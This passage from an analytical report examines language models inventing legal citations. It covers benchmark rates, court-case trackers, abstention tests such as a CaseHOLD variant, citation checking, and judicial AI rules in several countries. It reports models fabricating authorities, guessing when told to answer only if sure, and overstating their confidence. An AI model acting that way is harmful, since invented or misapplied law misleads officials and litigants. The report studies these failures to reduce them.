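| Manrique and colleagues | Legal rules cited in answers | No such rule | 1.6% |

The share of a model's answers that contain a false citation can be much higher than the share of its citations that are false. If 6.57 percent of a model's citations are false and each answer contains five, about 29 percent of the answers contain at least one false citation. That would be within the range Magesh and colleagues reported, although the two figures measure different things.

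Later writers also change the meaning of figures they repeat. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) describes the 17 to 33 percent from Magesh and colleagues as the share of responses with false or fabricated citations, but that figure also includes wrong answers that cited real sources.

Ovcharov's own experiment shows how much the measured rate of invented citations depends on the reference database. He asked four models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked whether the statute articles they cited appeared in a database built from court decisions. When the database was built from about 33,000 decisions, 15 to 21 percent of the citations seemed to be invented. Ten weeks later he checked the same answers against a version built from 58 million decisions, and the rate was between 0.1 and 1.1 percent.

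The smaller database had flagged 54 articles as missing, and all of them were real. The larger one flagged only four. Two had numbers higher than the last article in the code they supposedly came from, and one was a real article that no court in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have been a repealed provision. The order of the models also changed between the two databases, and in both, the differences between models were too small to mean anything.

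The Princeton researchers avoided most of this problem by using Westlaw as well as CourtListener. Their eight figures can be compared with one another because the prompts, databases and definition stayed the same.

### Counting court cases

The most widely quoted evidence comes from actual lawsuits. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the AI Hallucination Cases database, the public tracker that Demir cites. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he started it in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. The database had 1,522 entries in late May 2026, 2,203 by October and 2,334 by 23 November.

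Judges account for very few of the incidents. Cheong and colleagues report 16 judges for April 2026, probably from the same database, which is 1.2 percent of the incidents. The number must have grown since, because Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as responsible in *H. C. v. Contreras*, the Fresno case from late May.

#### What the database leaves out

Charlotin records decisions in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on made-up material, and discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark. He also includes a few in which AI use was only alleged. He does not try to cover every false citation, and he finds more American cases than others because American court records are easier to search. AFP's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that 1,116 of about 1,600 entries came from the United States in June 2026.

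These rules capture invented law in lawyers' filings better than in official decisions. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the opponent or the judge may notice, and the judge can write about it in the ruling. When a judge cites one, another court usually has to point it out, which requires an appeal. A tax assessment that cites invented rulings enters the database only if the taxpayer goes to court and the court discusses the problem. The Birmingham police report about Maccabi's supporters would not qualify, because it was not part of a lawsuit.

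National counts differ because their compilers use different rules. For Britain, Charlotin had 59 cases in June. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in October but includes suspected and disputed cases. For Canada, *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 111 decisions up to 10 March 2026 that mentioned at least 211 non-existent cases. The court did not identify the false citations in 54 of those decisions, so even a complete collection of rulings would not give a complete list of invented citations.

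#### Why a count is not a rate

The number of recorded cases depends on how many documents people write with AI, what share of those contain a false authority, and how often someone notices and a court writes about it. Suppose people file 100,000 such documents in a year, 2 percent contain a false authority, and courts report a tenth of those. The database gains 200 cases. The next year people file 300,000 documents and only 1 percent contain a false authority, but courts now look for them and report a fifth. The database gains 600 cases, three times as many as the year before, even though the error rate has halved.

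These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But use and detection have both clearly grown since 2023, so the eightfold increase in cases over a year that AFP reported in June could have happened whether models were getting better, getting worse or staying the same. In February the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (2026) used the database to support its view that the problem "shows no sign of abating", which was a fair description of the courts' workload but not of the models.

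A chart of the running total is even less informative, because a running total cannot fall. Liu and colleagues plot the running total of false filings beside the error rates of the ChatGPT models, which makes the problem in court appear to worsen steadily even when the number of new false filings falls from one month to the next.

To obtain a rate, researchers would have to look up every citation in a random sample of recent decisions, including citations that nobody has questioned. This would be slow, but it would also show how many invented authorities judges and agencies have missed.

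#### The decline during 2026

The quarterly figures recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. At that pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. He does not consider hallucinations a major problem and told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". His opinion is more credible because he has developed a program that checks citations and would gain business if the problem were bigger.

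However, the latest quarters are probably incomplete. The database grew by 812 entries between late May and 23 November. Of these, 493 are decisions from July onwards, and perhaps another 145 are from June, if that month had a third of the second quarter's cases. The remaining 170 or so must be older decisions that Charlotin found late. He will presumably find more from the summer and autumn. Late additions could easily erase the difference between the first and third quarters, although they are less likely to raise the fourth to the earlier level.

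Lawyers may also account for part of any real decline. Those who have read about fines may check citations more carefully, and some now use software to find false ones before they file. Judges who see such cases every week may also stop writing about them at length, and the database would then miss those cases.

The court figures also lag behind the technology. The prosecutor in Hannah Payne's case used AI for briefs and a proposed order in 2025, and the Supreme Court of Georgia ruled in May 2026. A decision from late 2026 may involve a 2025 model, and the effect of the newest models on court cases will not be visible until 2027.

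### Will better models solve the problem?

Lee, an English barrister, predicted in February 2025, when he knew of two or three British cases, that the technology would soon improve enough to make them insignificant. He now writes that he was wrong. Macintosh Zheng saw "little room for optimism" in the Canadian figures, which rose from seven decisions in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with 24 more in the first ten weeks of 2026. He also builds a citation checker, and his assessment, unlike Charlotin's, agrees with his commercial interest. Both men counted cases, so neither showed that the models had failed to improve.

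The prediction is more plausible now than it was in 2025. The strongest models almost never invent a Thai statute, and most of the errors in Colombia involved real law. If models keep improving, the best ones may rarely invent entire cases. GPT-5.1 suggests that progress can reverse, but it is only one model.

Officials do not always use the best systems, though, so an average over the leading models is a poor guide to the tool a particular official uses. A probationary tax officer or an unpaid intern is likely to use whatever is free, and a small model can be years behind an expensive one in its knowledge of the law. AFP reports that the people responsible for false filings mostly used ordinary chatbots, especially ChatGPT.

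Better models may also leave errors that are harder to find. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer whose brief contained seven inaccurate or invented quotations from earlier rulings. A law clerk had already found false quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it, according to AFP. If such errors replace invented cases, the number of errors that courts detect could fall faster than the number of bad decisions.

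A lower error rate may also lead people to stop checking citations. Someone who checks the first 20 citations from a model that gets a quarter of them wrong will almost certainly find a false one. With an error rate of 1.23 percent, there is a 78 percent chance that all 20 are real. An official who finds no false citations among the first 20 has good reason to trust the model, but if they stop checking and handle 1,000 citations a year, they would pass on about 12 false ones annually.

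## What a model can do when asked for legal authority

Since even newer models sometimes invent law, developers and researchers have also tried to change how a model responds when someone asks it for a statute or a case. They began with general warnings and then connected models to legal databases. More recently they have worked on abstention, in which a model reports it has no suitable authority, and on having the model check its answer before showing it.

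### Warnings

A standing notice that the model can make mistakes costs the developer almost nothing and never blocks a useful answer. But it works only if the reader checks the answer, and it doesn't help the reader choose what to check. In the Princeton tests, 1.23 percent of the citations from GPT-4o in mid-2024 were false, so a warning on every citation would have been unnecessary about 99 times in 100. People easily learn to ignore a warning that is so rarely needed. The notice also appears only on the user's screen. Judge Scott, who signed the order against Hannah Payne, would not have seen one, because the prosecutor gave her a draft order and not the chatbot's answer.

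A model may make something up even when the user tells it not to. OpenAI's paper *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the researcher Adam Kalai, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Zhang and colleagues, whom Demir cites, told models to stop if there was no factual basis for a legal argument, and most of the models wrote one anyway.

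### Retrieval

With retrieval, the model can copy a case name and number from the documents a search has found instead of recalling them. Retrieval is particularly well suited to citations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models ought to learn references better than one-off facts, because authors, publishers and libraries usually mention a publication many times. Models have still often invented references. The researchers suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

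Retrieval should prevent many invented names and numbers, but the commercial research tools that use it still gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of test questions. Taranukhin and Shwartz distinguish several causes. The search may return a rule that has since changed, a problem that calls for an index of effective dates. Or the model may overstate a ruling that the search correctly found, which a better search would not fix. The retrieved documents also cannot show what the search missed, such as a later decision that overruled the one it found.

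A search that returns nothing or only poor results is the most dangerous case, because the model can answer from memory without telling the user. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites work by Joren and colleagues, who gave leading commercial models too little information to answer a question. The models often made up an answer instead of declining, and they became more confident when the researchers added more material that was still insufficient. A few loosely related rulings could therefore do more harm than no search results.

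Retrieval also requires good legal databases, which are expensive, and it may make users less vigilant. Demir mentions *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which a federal court in New York reviewed filings in October 2026. Their author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Why models guess

A model with no good source could say so. OpenAI argues that the way developers train and test models discourages this.

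The first stage of training teaches a model to imitate a large body of text. An arbitrary fact, such as a person's birthday, may appear in that text only once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training is meant to reduce such errors, but developers judge the results largely by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

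Suppose a model can name a case that has a 30 percent chance of being the right one. Under the usual scoring, naming it earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses three points, naming the case earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so declining is better. In general, if p is the probability of being right and L is the penalty for being wrong, answering is better than declining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent sure when the penalty is one point, 75 percent when it is three and 90 percent when it is nine.

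OpenAI compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns show the scores per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini ranks higher under the usual scoring, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

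Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer when it is not. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree.

Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score. GPT-5, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42 because the safeguard also removed some right answers. A developer who looked only at that score would reject the safeguard. With a stated penalty of one point, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too. Even without the safeguard, telling GPT-5 about the one-point penalty raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18.

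The experiment supports the claim that scoring can discourage a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show that better scoring would be enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models had been told the penalties and still overestimated their chances of being right.

Some training may make this worse. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason through problems reduced their ability to abstain from answering by an average of 24 percent.

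### A test with the right authority removed

The most direct evidence on abstention in law comes from *Commit or Abstain?*, published in October 2026. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of questions made from American court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a few words in brackets that give the cited case's holding, which is what the court decided on the point. Each question hides those words and offers the original holding alongside four similarly worded ones from other cases.

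Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings fits. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. In one of these questions, the passage refuses a party a remedy that seemed better in hindsight and cites *In re Bernal*, a 2000 appeal decision. All six generative models, which answer in text like a chatbot, chose the substituted holding.

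He compared them with four "decision models", a type that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with a model called Jev. Decision models are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when the right one was there | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 63.9% |
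| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 73.6% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 78.4% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 60.8% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | 57.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 56.5% |
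| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 50.1% |

The generative models picked a holding for 38 to 86 percent of the questions that had no correct holding. Jev did so for 30 percent, but it also declined to answer 26 percent of the questions it could have answered.

Jev's low rate of wrong picks comes more from declining often than from skill at spotting a missing authority. Before Demir trained the small model Qwen3-8B for the task, it picked a holding in only 21.8 percent of the questions without a right one, but it also declined 58.1 percent of the questions that had one, too many to be useful. A better measure of the skill is how often a model gives "none" a higher probability on a question without the right holding than on a question with it. pplx-decider does so 89 percent of the time and Jev 78 percent. A user of pplx-decider could therefore reduce its wrong picks by accepting its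 answers only when the probability of "none" is low.

A generative model offers no such setting unless the user asks how confident it is, and the answer may be misleading. In a trial with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna's reported confidence in the holdings it picked averaged 91 percent when none of the choices was right.

The results probably overstate how often the best current systems would choose a wrong holding, because all the generative models tested were small or inexpensive, ran with little or no reasoning, and could reply only with the letter of an option. But the test was easier than real work in one way, because it offered "none of these" as a choice. A model answering an official's open question has to raise that possibility itself. The substituted holdings were real, so the test measures whether models misuse real authority, not whether they invent cases.

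### When caution pays

A wrong citation and an unnecessary refusal do different amounts of harm, so Demir scores a system by k × wrong citations + reviews. A review is an unnecessary refusal, in which the system passes a question to a person although the right holding was available, and k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than a review.

He used the formula to test combinations of models. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of questions and caused an unnecessary review in 3.0 percent. He then accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option. Wrong holdings fell to 9.4 percent and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7 percent, while the second model added only about 1 percent to the price. The table gives the resulting cost per 100 questions, in units of one review.

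| Value of k | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

Adding the second opinion is worthwhile once a wrong citation is about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Replacing Gemini with the more cautious Jev is worthwhile only if a wrong citation is more than about 25 times as bad. When the right holding was on the list, Jev picked a wrong one about 13 percent of the time, against 10 percent for Gemini, so the two models gave almost the same number of wrong citations overall.

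That threshold depends heavily on how often the right authority is missing, which Demir set at 31 percent. If it were missing half the time, Jev would do better from a k of about 4. If it were missing a quarter of the time, Jev would do worse at any k, because its extra errors on answerable questions would outweigh the benefit of its caution on the rest.

Demir knows of no measurement of k for legal research, but it is probably high for an official decision. Suppose an unnecessary lookup takes ten minutes, and a wrong citation that takes effect uses up 50 hours of lawyers' and courts' time. If nobody catches wrong citations before they take effect, k is 300. If later readers catch nine out of ten, k is still 30. These times are invented, but they are not excessive, given that the Faiz business lost its tax registration for eight months over an order with three false citations.

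Even at a k of 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2 percent or less. An official who used a system this way would still do most of the legal research, and the model would mainly sort the questions.

Courts and tax offices may not be able to send confidential files to an outside company for a second opinion. Demir therefore trained Qwen3-8B, which can run on an office's own computers, to imitate Jev's probabilities. The training took about 90 minutes on one workstation and raised the model's accuracy from 43.6 to 63.8 percent, almost the same as Jev's. Like Jev, the trained model also declined questions it could have answered, 24.6 percent of them. Training on the correct answers instead gave 74.9 percent accuracy, but the model then chose a wrong holding more often when none was right.

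### Checking before answering

A system with access to a legal database can check its draft against the sources before the user sees it, rather than rely on a second model's opinion. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest that the system list every claim that could affect what the user does, attach a source to each, test whether the source supports the claim, and remove or narrow the claims that fail. Separate citation checkers do part of this on finished documents, but by then a person may already have relied on the citation.

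The simplest step is to look up each citation by name and number together, which would catch the four invented judgments in the Vijayawada order. This takes one search per citation and needs a fairly complete database. About a tenth of the citations Liu and colleagues collected from older appeal briefs were missing from CourtListener, so a system that deleted every citation it could not find there would delete many citations to real cases.

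Quotations need a stricter rule. If a program copies them from a document it has fetched, the model cannot make up the words. The assistant in the Los Angeles trial discarded any quotation that the software could not find in the case file. Either method would expose paragraphs like the two that the Essel tribunal credited to real judgments. However, the program needs the full text, and an exact quotation can still mislead if the next paragraph contains an exception.

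Some citations will remain unconfirmed, and the system should mark each one. Unlike a general warning, marks on two citations out of 15 show the reader which to check first. They stop being useful in this way if the database is so poor that half the citations are marked. Marks can also disappear when someone pastes the text into an order, so a drafting tool could instead replace the unconfirmed citation with a visible gap and a note that the point needs authority. The Buckeye Trust order shows that officials sometimes sign documents with drafting notes still in them, but a leftover note does far less harm than an invented precedent.

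The user's question may contain the error. Roxanne Chung Bonar, the lawyer in the California dog case, believed *Marriage of Twigg* was real and may have got its false date and page numbers from AI tools. A system that looked up *Twigg* before adding details could have shown her that the citation leads to a criminal case. Correcting the user is harder when the law is real but the user has misunderstood it. In their example of an appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, Taranukhin and Shwartz want the model to cite the 60-day rule instead of confirming the user's 30 days. That requires reading beyond the paragraph that seems to answer the question.

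Nobody has yet tested this whole sequence on officials' work, so its effect is uncertain. The most reliable steps are checking that a ruling exists and that quotations from it are accurate, because a program can do both by exact comparison. Deciding whether a ruling supports a claim takes judgment, and a model that misread the ruling while drafting may misread it again while checking.

### Whether the source licenses the claim

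A model that cites real but irrelevant law can get a nearly perfect score if developers measure only whether cited sources exist. In the Colombian test, nearly all the wrong rules that the models cited were real. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore propose judging whether a source gives "legal warrant" for a claim. The source has to exist, support the claim, apply in the right jurisdiction and to the facts, still be in force, and have the rank that the model gives it. A dissenting judge's opinion, for example, fails the last condition if the model presents it as the court's ruling.

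They also want to score what the model does when the support for a legal claim is weak or missing. It can answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, correct a false premise or abstain, and a good reply may combine several of these. A reply that states an unsupported deadline as settled law would get no credit on this score, however good the rest was. A reply that refuses entirely when the model could have given part of the answer would get only limited credit.

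To try the scheme, the researchers wrote six legal questions and three answers to each by hand, then extracted 42 pairs of a claim and its source. Every answer that applied the usual rule cited a real source on the right subject, so all of them would have passed a check that the source exists. Several still gave the user a rule that did not fit the facts. The researchers wrote the answers to produce such failures, so the exercise shows that reviewers can apply the labels but does not measure how often real models fail this way.

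The main practical objection is the amount of expert work required, which Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate at 125 to 250 hours for a test with 250 questions. Another objection is that lawyers disagree about what a case supports. Taranukhin and Shwartz answer that reviewers should record the disagreement and that a model should get credit for reporting it. They also accept that their proposal matters less if it rarely changes which models rank highest.

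The official cases give good reason to accept this drawback. The Fresno judge relied on a real statute that her ruling misdescribed, and the penalty order against the diamond importer Gadiya cited real judgments that did not support it. A model that passed every test of whether its cited authorities exist could still have produced both errors.

### A system that cannot propose case law

Developers can also prevent a model from suggesting legal authority. In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) approved Garfield.Law, the AI-based law firm that the Supreme Court of India later described in the Essel ruling. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims process, up to trial. The SRA said in its news release that the system "will not be able to propose relevant case law", because the regulator considers this a high-risk area for language models.

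The restriction is one of several safeguards. The client must approve every step, and named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces. The firm also promised to monitor claims more closely in its first phase. Approval took eight months, according to the Law Gazette. The firm's co-founder, Philip Young, describes the system in the International Bar Association's *Future of law* as a hybrid of a language model and a deterministic expert system, which gives the same result whenever it receives the same facts.

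This design should prevent invented precedents almost completely, provided the software does block them and users do not add their own. The regulator's account describes assurances it obtained before launch, so it does not show how many errors the system makes in use. The design also suits Garfield's work unusually well, because a claim for an unpaid invoice mostly needs the contract, the amount and the right form, and seldom depends on precedent.

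A tax office could use a similar tool to summarise a file and lay out an order, which would help with much of the drafting, while leaving a person to find the authorities. But an officer who needs a case and gets none from the approved tool may ask a free chatbot instead, as the intern in New Jersey did despite a ban. The restriction would work better if the office also gave its staff a good database and time to use it.

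### OpenAI's published rules

Most people who ask AI for legal authority use a general chatbot, which has no such restriction. Its behaviour depends largely on the developer's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, so a user cannot assume that they always comply.

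The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. The December version ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. It doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it is compatible with both a small penalty for errors and a large one. If a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a model that is 70 percent sure of a case should name it when a wrong answer loses one point and decline when it loses three.

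OpenAI changed the rules again on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* report that the update clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A request for more details about *Marriage of Twigg* rests on a false premise, and a model's lack of access to a case database is a limit that a lawyer needs to know about.

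### Drafting for an official

A model could be more cautious when asked to draft a ruling, a tax assessment or a police decision. The argument follows from Demir's formula. When a lawyer drafts a brief, the opponent and the judge may still catch a false citation. When an official drafts a decision, it may take effect before anyone outside the office reads it, so a false citation does more harm. An unnecessary refusal also does less harm, because most officials have a duty to use legal sources and better access to them than the public has.

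Demir thinks the lawyer or firm using a tool, not the vendor, should decide how much risk to accept. This is reasonable when the user or a consenting client bears the consequences, but it is a poor fit for official decisions. In the KMG Wires case, a less cautious tool would have saved the tax officer time, while the company faced the additional tax. A public body should set the level of caution for all its staff, and individual officers should not be able to lower it.

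The model cannot always identify who is using it, though. An intern may ask only for cases on a narrow point and later paste the answer into an opinion. Text written for an advocate can also end up in a judge's order. Hannah Payne's prosecutor used AI for briefs and for a proposed order, and the same false cases appeared in both. If a model applied looser citation standards for advocates, some of those citations would therefore reach judges. It should look up citations and refuse to invent them, regardless of the user or the document.

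If the model can see that it is drafting a decision, it should also search for authority against the proposed result. An officer who asks only for cases that support an addition to a company's income may get only those cases, even from an honest search. In the KMG case, the company's lawyer said that several High Courts had decided the point the other way. The model should also give the official a list of the authorities, with the passages it relied on and anything it could not confirm. If it finds no authority for the result, it should leave the legal reason blank, since a missing reason may mean that the official has no power to make the decision.

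These steps would slow officials down, and some would switch to a less demanding tool. The steps would also help with false facts. For example, a police assistant required to attach a match record to the claim about Maccabi and West Ham would have found none.

### People without a lawyer

More cautious models could hurt people who have nobody else to ask. A lawyer can search Westlaw if a model refuses to answer, but a tenant facing eviction may miss the hearing. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. In New York, 98 percent of tenants in eviction cases had no lawyer in 2013. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a survey in which low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92 percent of their civil legal problems.

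This is a strong objection to refusing legal questions altogether, and to a model as cautious as Jev, which declined a quarter of the questions it could have answered. It is a much weaker objection to refusing to supply a citation the system cannot confirm. An invented case does not help the tenant, who is also less able than a lawyer to discover that it is false. If the tenant cites it, a court may reject the argument or impose a penalty.

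Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that the model refuse only the part it cannot support. For example, it can explain how to file an appeal and say that it cannot give the deadline until it knows where and when the decision was made. Asking for missing facts is especially important when the user has no legal training, because such users often do not know which details matter. A study by Yang and colleagues, cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, found that when users left out necessary information, models filled the gap with an assumption 41.1 percent of the time.

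A partial answer still leaves people with work to do, and some will not manage it. A model that gives no precedent should at least identify which court's decisions would apply and where to search them for free. In Canada, it could link to CanLII. In the United States, where free databases have gaps, people may need a law library or a legal aid office.

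## What courts and governments require, and what automated checks catch

Courts and governments have also made rules for officials, since a cautious model doesn't help when an official uses a different one. Most of these rules require or recommend that officials verify what AI produces. Few name a specific step that a colleague could later confirm, such as printing every cited case, which Judge Wingate told his staff to do. Naming a step matters because someone who trusts a citation may believe they have verified it when they haven't.

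### Colombia and Brazil

In January 2023 a Colombian judge upheld an order in favour of a boy with autism, whose health insurer had charged fees for his care. The judge asked ChatGPT questions about the case and copied its answers into the ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the ruling in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional, 2024) and held it valid, because the judge had reached the decision before using ChatGPT. The court inferred this from the ruling's text, which gives the legal grounds and the result before the questions to ChatGPT. That is weak evidence, since a judge can write the parts of a ruling in any order.

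The court also set out what judges must do if they use AI, according to an official summary by the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), the council that administers Colombia's courts. Judges must be trained in the tool and verify that its information is real and fits the case. They must also tell the parties that they used it, explain why they needed it and show which parts of the decision contain its output. The judge in the autism case had only partly met these duties, and some of the information from ChatGPT was not entirely accurate.

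The duty to show where the AI's output was used is the most useful for catching invented law, because the losing side then knows which citations to look up first. The Colombian court also ruled out asking a general chatbot how to decide a case, and warned that checking the answers could take more work than the tool saves.

Under the Constitutional Court's ruling, a judge who does not rigorously verify AI output breaches a legal duty. The ruling sets no penalty, so enforcement depends on higher courts and the ordinary disciplinary bodies. The court ordered the council to publish a guide within four months and to send the ruling to every court in the country.

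Brazil relies more on records. The National Justice Council, which had questioned the judge in Acre about his 2023 ruling, updated its rules in *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, 2025). Judges may use public chatbots as an aid, preferably through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court has no system, they may pay for one themselves, provided they take training and report their use. They must verify and review the output and remain fully responsible for the information in their decisions.

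The resolution does not explain how to verify a citation, but it does require a court's internal system to record automatically when generative AI is used to help write a ruling, even if the judge chooses not to mention it in the text. Courts must also report adverse events, which include incidents that harm their services, to a national committee within 72 hours of discovering them, with the causes and the corrections made. A ruling with invented precedents would arguably qualify, though the resolution's definition of an adverse event does not mention them.

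The committee monitors compliance "without disciplinary character", which may make courts more willing to report errors, but it can pass its findings to a body that can act. Monitoring is weakest for private use, because use can be recorded automatically only if the tool is connected to the court's system. If an adviser uses a personal ChatGPT account, as may have happened in Acre, the court learns of it only if someone reports it. *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, 2026) changed the committee's membership but not these duties.

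### The United States

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes the federal courts' interim guidance of 31 July 2025 as "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance recommends that judges and staff independently verify all AI output, take extreme care with new legal questions and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. It also advises against delegating decisions to AI. The judiciary has not published the guidance, so outsiders know it mainly from the office's letter to Senator Grassley.

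The office called the guidance temporary, but more than a year later the courts were still working on a replacement. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, reports that the courts' AI task force had identified more than 60 issues by September 2026 and prepared 30 recommendations. Its chairman, appeals judge Sidney Thomas, expected further work within a year. Meanwhile, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). The National Center for State Courts told Law360 it knew of no state court system that requires judges to take AI training.

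California's Judicial Council approved a rule and a standard on 18 July 2025. The rule requires courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address invented output (Demir). *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* reports that a court may also ban the technology (Clough, 2025). In April, the courts' AI task force had presented a model policy that courts could adopt or change. The model policy covers everything court staff do with generative AI, but applies to judges only for tasks outside their adjudicative role (California Courts, 2025).

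Rulings therefore fall under the separate standard. The appeal court in the dispute over the dog Kyra read that standard as covering only AI use by judges and their staff. A local policy based on the model also would not have required the commissioner to look up the two false cases in the lawyer's draft.

Changing the rules for lawyers could close part of this gap. Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. In Texas, a proposed rule would make anyone who signs a filing vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Either rule would be more useful if it expressly covered proposed orders, since a judge may sign those without changes.

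### England, South Korea and India

Judges in England and Wales received new guidance in April and October 2025. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) describes the main risks and suggests ways to minimise them. It applies to clerks and judicial assistants as well as judges. In the announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), Lord Justice Birss emphasised that judges are personally responsible "for all material produced in their name".

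Personal responsibility makes it clear who is to blame for an invented case, but it does not give a second person the task of finding it. The October 2025 version was still current a year later, when the judiciary published the *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary). In the statement, the judiciary promises "strict safeguards and robust testing" for AI tools. The statement is addressed to the senior judges and officials who introduce those tools, so it is more about which systems the courts adopt than how a judge checks a particular citation.

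South Korea has focused on false citations by lawyers. *AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms* (Lee, 2026) reports that the National Court Administration wants a law letting courts fine lawyers for citing false statutes or precedents. It also wants parties to disclose whether they used AI. Courts can already ask for disciplinary measures or charge a party for delays. One judge in Seoul used to point out non-existent cases in footnotes, but there are now so many that the judge does so in the main text.

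In February 2026 the administration also added a function to its public website that shows whether a case number exists. The losing side can use it as well as the judge, but users still have to check that the case name matches the number. Judges also received a guidebook with prompts for detecting false precedents with AI, but this method is safe only if the AI searches a database.

The disciplinary rules that India's Supreme Court ordered in the Essel case apply to lawyers, not to judges or officials. Gujarat's tax department went further and requires its own officers to reproduce the original paragraph whenever an AI tool has paraphrased a judgment.

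### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Systems for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from rulings, are not in this category. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A court that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

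The Act's original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for this category. The duties would do little about errors like those in the known cases. The category depends mainly on the provider's intended purpose, so it fits a research tool sold to courts much better than a general chatbot that a judge uses on a private account. The duty of human oversight is also general, and an official can oversee a system without opening the sources it cites.

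### Which rules make someone open the source

| Rules | What the official has to do | Who follows up |
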